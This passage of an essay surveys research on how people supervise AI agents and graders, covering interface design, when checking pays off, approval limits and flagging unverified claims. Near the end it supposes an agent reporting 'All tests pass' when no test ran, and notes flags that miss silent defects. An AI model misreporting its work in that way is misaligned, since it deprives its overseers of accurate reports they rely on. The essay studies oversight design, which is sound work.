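Supervisors do much of their work before there is a report to read. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits for agents in advance and planned the work with them, as well as watching them and reviewing the results. Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skipped an agent's displayed reasoning because it took too much time or attention. One said that following the reasoning closely turned a user who benefits from AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

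In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with grading experience check an AI's marks on student answers and then design a better interface for the task. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most started by marking every answer themselves, then compared their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored.

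The graders wanted to know what their job was, understand how the AI reached its marks, contribute something worthwhile, and have contact with other people or with the AI. Their paper designs grouped unusual answers together and showed how certain the AI was. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers, because accepting each one would draw them back into marking everything. One group separated finding errors from fixing them.

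Their wish for worthwhile work can affect how well they supervise. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a supervisor is effective only if she can change what happens, knows enough about the situation, has control over her own actions, and wants to reduce the risk. Better displays mainly improve her knowledge of the situation. A bored grader who has the answers, the marking scheme and the power to change marks may still stop looking for errors.

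Faas and colleagues did not test whether the graders' designs would help people find more errors. One grader suggested starting with the marks the AI is least sure of, but this works only if the AI tends to be unsure when it is wrong. Some graders also wanted the AI to behave like a human colleague, which the researchers warn could increase bias.

### Where analysis is worth the time

Checking can make results worse. In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) summarise a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone. The combination did better when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Given extra time to think, a supervisor who is less accurate than the system on a type of case may reject a correct answer.

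Checking takes a supervisor time even when she is the better judge. Suppose five extra minutes of checking always reveal any defect she would otherwise have missed. If one piece of work in three has such a defect, she spends an average of 15 minutes per defect found. If only one in 50 does, she spends more than four hours. Those hours may be well spent on hospital software but not on a page of holiday photographs. As agents improve, defects become rarer and each one takes longer to find.

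*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore proposes limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people save their attention for decisions that need human judgement. The designer then has to identify those decisions. Some are easy to list in advance, such as deleting files or spending money. Others depend on what the agent did, and the log can help identify them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that no logged action verified. A computer could then flag "All tests pass" when no test had run, and the supervisor would have a specific conflict to investigate, as she does when an ecological display reveals a leak.

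Such a flag would not have caught the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues describe, because the checks had run and passed. A supervisor who examines only flagged work would never find out how many such defects she is letting through. She could examine a few unflagged pieces at random each week, running her own tests before she reads the agent's report. If she examines 20 thoroughly and finds three defects, she knows that the flags are missing too much, and she has analyzed only 20 reports instead of several hundred.
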